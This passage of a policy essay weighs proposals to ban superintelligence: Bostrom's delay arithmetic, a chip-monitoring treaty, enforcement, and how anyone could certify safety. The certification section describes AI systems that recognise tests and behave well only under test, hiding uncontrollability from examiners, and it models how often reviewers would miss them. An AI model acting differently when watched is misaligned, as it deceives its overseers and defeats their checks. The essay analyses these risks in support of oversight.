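The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. A 1 in 40 chance of dying each year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The actual number is lower because most people with decades left to live are in little danger of dying soon. If we set the yearly chance at 0.8 per cent to match actual deaths, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a fifth each year grows from 3.2 years to more than eight.

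The model also counts only people who exist now, as Bostrom states. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and research cuts it by 5 per cent a year. Under the model, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when there is still a 32 per cent chance of killing everybody. Waiting fifty years would reduce that to 4 per cent, but it comes out worse in the model because about seven in ten of today's people would have died by then. Anyone who gives even modest weight to whether there are people in 2200 would find this a strange reason to accept eight times the risk.

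One critic based an objection on footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom says that the risk of doom could also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. On that reading, the simple comparison treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but the gamble is arguably worse, because survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild.

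Bostrom replied that the comparison identifies only the conditions under which launching raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that a massacre would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some people think matters in itself. He thus defends the arithmetic but concedes that it cannot justify a launch on its own. The critic's argument succeeds against anyone who bases policy on life expectancy alone.

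Häggström objects that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of their preferences. He thinks an ordinary person would not accept a 95 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030, or even a 1 per cent risk, in return for a life of a thousand years. An advocate of speed could say that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism. Bengtson's conditions concern future people, but the complaint of paternalism applies at least as well to living people, who can speak for themselves.

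Bostrom considers people's concern for their families and argues that it roughly cancels out, because the young want their parents to live as much as the old want their grandchildren to be safe. This answer covers only relatives who are already alive, not the wish that humanity should continue, which he leaves for a separate analysis from an impersonal point of view. In the online discussion he defended working out one moral theory at a time, and pointed out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but few voters would conclude that they should risk there being no later citizens.

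The paper's most important point holds despite these objections. Every year of delay has victims, many of them old, sick or poor, and a ban's supporters should count them. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, a ten-year delay would cause about 620 million deaths, or nearly 8 per cent of the people alive today. On a simple count of living people, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points. Ten years of research that reduced a 20 per cent risk by a fifth each year would cut it by 18 points. If the research reduced the risk by only 5 per cent a year, the cut would be 8 points and the delay would barely be worthwhile. Counting later generations makes a longer wait much easier to justify, but the research must still reduce the risk.

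Other research could reduce what people lose by waiting. Bostrom says that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, it might make sense to wait fifty years, since most people alive now could expect to live to see the result. A government that bans superintelligence therefore has a special reason to pay for research on ageing and to exempt narrow medical AI from the ban.

### Whether governments could keep it out of reach

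Training a leading AI system takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would use this scarcity as the barrier. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025, and would monitor runs above 10²². Anyone whose chips had more computing power than sixteen of the leading chips of the time, worth about $500,000, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them.

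Controlling chips alone would not work for long, because programmers keep finding methods that need less computation. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, a developer would need only about one 59,000th as much, and ordinary computers might eventually be enough. So the treaty would also restrict research on such methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

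The research ban looks like the weakest part of the plan, because an idea is much easier to hide than a building full of chips. AI systems can also increasingly do the research themselves, and even in 2025 some companies said that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. Scher and colleagues warned that if existing systems could automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how people trained new ones. ControlAI's bill would make it a crime to pursue AI research carried out by systems that act largely on their own. Enforcing that would require closer supervision of ordinary computing than the treaty was designed to provide, and each year of delay makes the original plan less likely to work.

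A ban also has to cover everyone capable of breaking it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that an American and Chinese halt without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Bostrom warns that work could move to secret military projects or less scrupulous states. If chips kept improving during a halt, developers might also advance dangerously fast when it ended. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use so that people could still benefit from current AI, but they admit that a country that broke the treaty could then advance quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay such a country by a decade or more, but it would be much worse for everyone else.

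### Who could certify that it is safe

The October 2025 statement does not specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists. Developers know most about their own systems, but they also have the most to gain from approval. Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese governments would have to agree, and either might refuse because its own companies were behind. Scientists could vote, but if 38 per cent of them still saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the rest would hardly form a consensus.

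Even impartial judges would need tests that work. In Bostrom's model, the chance that a system fails a safety test equals the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. A system with a 20 per cent risk would then pass five independent tests about a third of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk 59 per cent of the time. Such tests would identify the worst systems, but Bostrom observes that they usually could not distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, which is an enormous difference when everyone's survival is at stake.

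A system might also behave well only because it recognized a test. Häggström says there is growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic's own research, that AI systems are beginning to show the awareness they would need for this. Suppose that 20 per cent of candidate systems are uncontrollable and that half of those can hide it from every available test. If a system passes them all, the chance that it is uncontrollable is still

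0.10 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 11 per cent,

and repeating the tests will not reduce it. The reviewers would be missing half of the uncontrollable systems. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent risk, a permanent ban became better than a reviewed one once they missed more than 36 per cent.

Certifiers therefore need evidence that a system cannot fake. Researchers can sometimes find features inside a model that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, though Scher and colleagues say that most of its workings remain opaque. A record of correctly predicting failures in many weaker systems would be stronger evidence than a list of passed tests, but that success might not carry over to a system much cleverer than its examiners. Other AI systems could help as examiners, but people would first have to know that they could trust those systems.

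Rival countries could examine each other's systems. Chinese examiners would have good reason to look for faults in an American system, and vice versa. They would also be tempted to invent faults, so each objection should come with a test that a third team could repeat. A certificate should apply to one system under stated conditions of use, because approving a whole class of technology would let through later systems that nobody had examined.

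The condition about public support lets people decide whether to accept whatever risk remains, though no vote can show that a system is safe. Häggström asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, which is far more than a poll of Americans could establish. The vote would mean little if developers used the AI to win it, so a system awaiting approval should surely have no part in the campaign. ControlAI's bill would require developers to take precautions against improving certain AI abilities, including the ability to manipulate people.

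If nobody can issue a certificate, a temporary ban becomes permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom suggests this could also happen because the people in charge may always be of an age and state of health that make waiting a few more decades seem prudent. When those decades have passed, their successors may decide to wait again for the same reason. A fixed date like 2040 might at least force governments to defend a further delay in public. But the ban should not lapse on that date if the answer is still unknown, because a system that failed could make every later review pointless. Frequent reviews are also risky, because a conference every three years would give governments twenty chances in sixty years to lift the ban wrongly.

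### Enforcement by two great powers

The proposed treaty is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one way, because the United States and China would also have to stop. But those two countries would have far more say than any other about when to resume. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the executive council would not have to adopt them. Unless the council admitted new members, a Nigerian born in 2030 might spend her life under a ban that her government could not amend or help to lift.

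If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, the treaty would allow its parties to sabotage that state's computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, even if that state had never joined. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and stop once the danger had passed. The executive council would review each attack, so the United States and China would help to judge their own conduct. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty is meant to prevent.

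Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that racing ahead carries a greater risk of tyranny, because so few people might control the result. This is persuasive as a comparison with an unregulated race, but governments could also regulate AI companies without giving anyone the right to bomb data centres. Watching chips is at least much less intrusive than watching people. ControlAI's bill forbids inspectors to enter private homes and allows what they learn to be used only to enforce the act. It limits emergency orders to six months at a time and requires ministers to give Parliament reasons for renewing them. The bill could sensibly have set a time limit on the ban itself too, and required reasons for renewing it.

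### The best case on each side

Advocates of a ban can start from the builders' own estimates, without having to show that superintelligence would probably kill us. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is vastly greater than the risks that governments accept from a nuclear power station, and almost none of the people exposed have agreed to it. After a halt, later generations could still build the technology, and they may know how to control it, but a failed launch would leave them nothing. If the builders are right that the benefits will be immense, those benefits will still be worth having in twenty years.

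Opponents can accept much of this and still reject the ban. Waiting may be easy for people who are comfortable, but about 62 million people die every year, and the dying cannot wait. Nobody has shown how to certify that a superintelligence is safe, so a promise to lift the ban once it is safe may be worthless. Research restrictions might also stop open laboratories and leave secret ones running, so that the first superintelligence would come from the people least willing to accept inspection. In that case, letting a careful company build it first could be safer than imposing a ban that only careful companies would obey.

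The argument for stopping before superintelligence is stronger, if the halt covers all the leading developers and somebody uses the time well. It relies on estimates that many builders share, and a halt would protect people who have had no say. The argument for a permanent ban is much weaker. It assumes that nobody will ever learn to control such a system, which today's evidence cannot show, and a ban would deny later generations a benefit they might be able to enjoy safely. Sanders and Casar could answer much of this objection by adding a condition for lifting the ban and narrowing their definition, without allowing anything dangerous sooner.

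How long the halt should last depends mostly on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody has measured well. Governments could commission independent teams to predict how new systems will fail and to publish how often their predictions are correct. If the predictions improved rapidly, a halt of several years might be enough. If they did not improve at all, waiting would be harder to justify as a benefit to people alive today, but launching would be no safer, so the decision would rest on concern for later generations.

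Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by one country alone would gain about six months. That might help with testing a finished system, but not with solving alignment. An American law that stopped only American companies could even leave the decision to a government that had not promised to stop. Both bills would therefore require their governments to seek an international ban. Until other countries agree, a government could still prepare by locating the chips and training inspectors. Any treaty would need both, and neither would deprive anyone of a cure.
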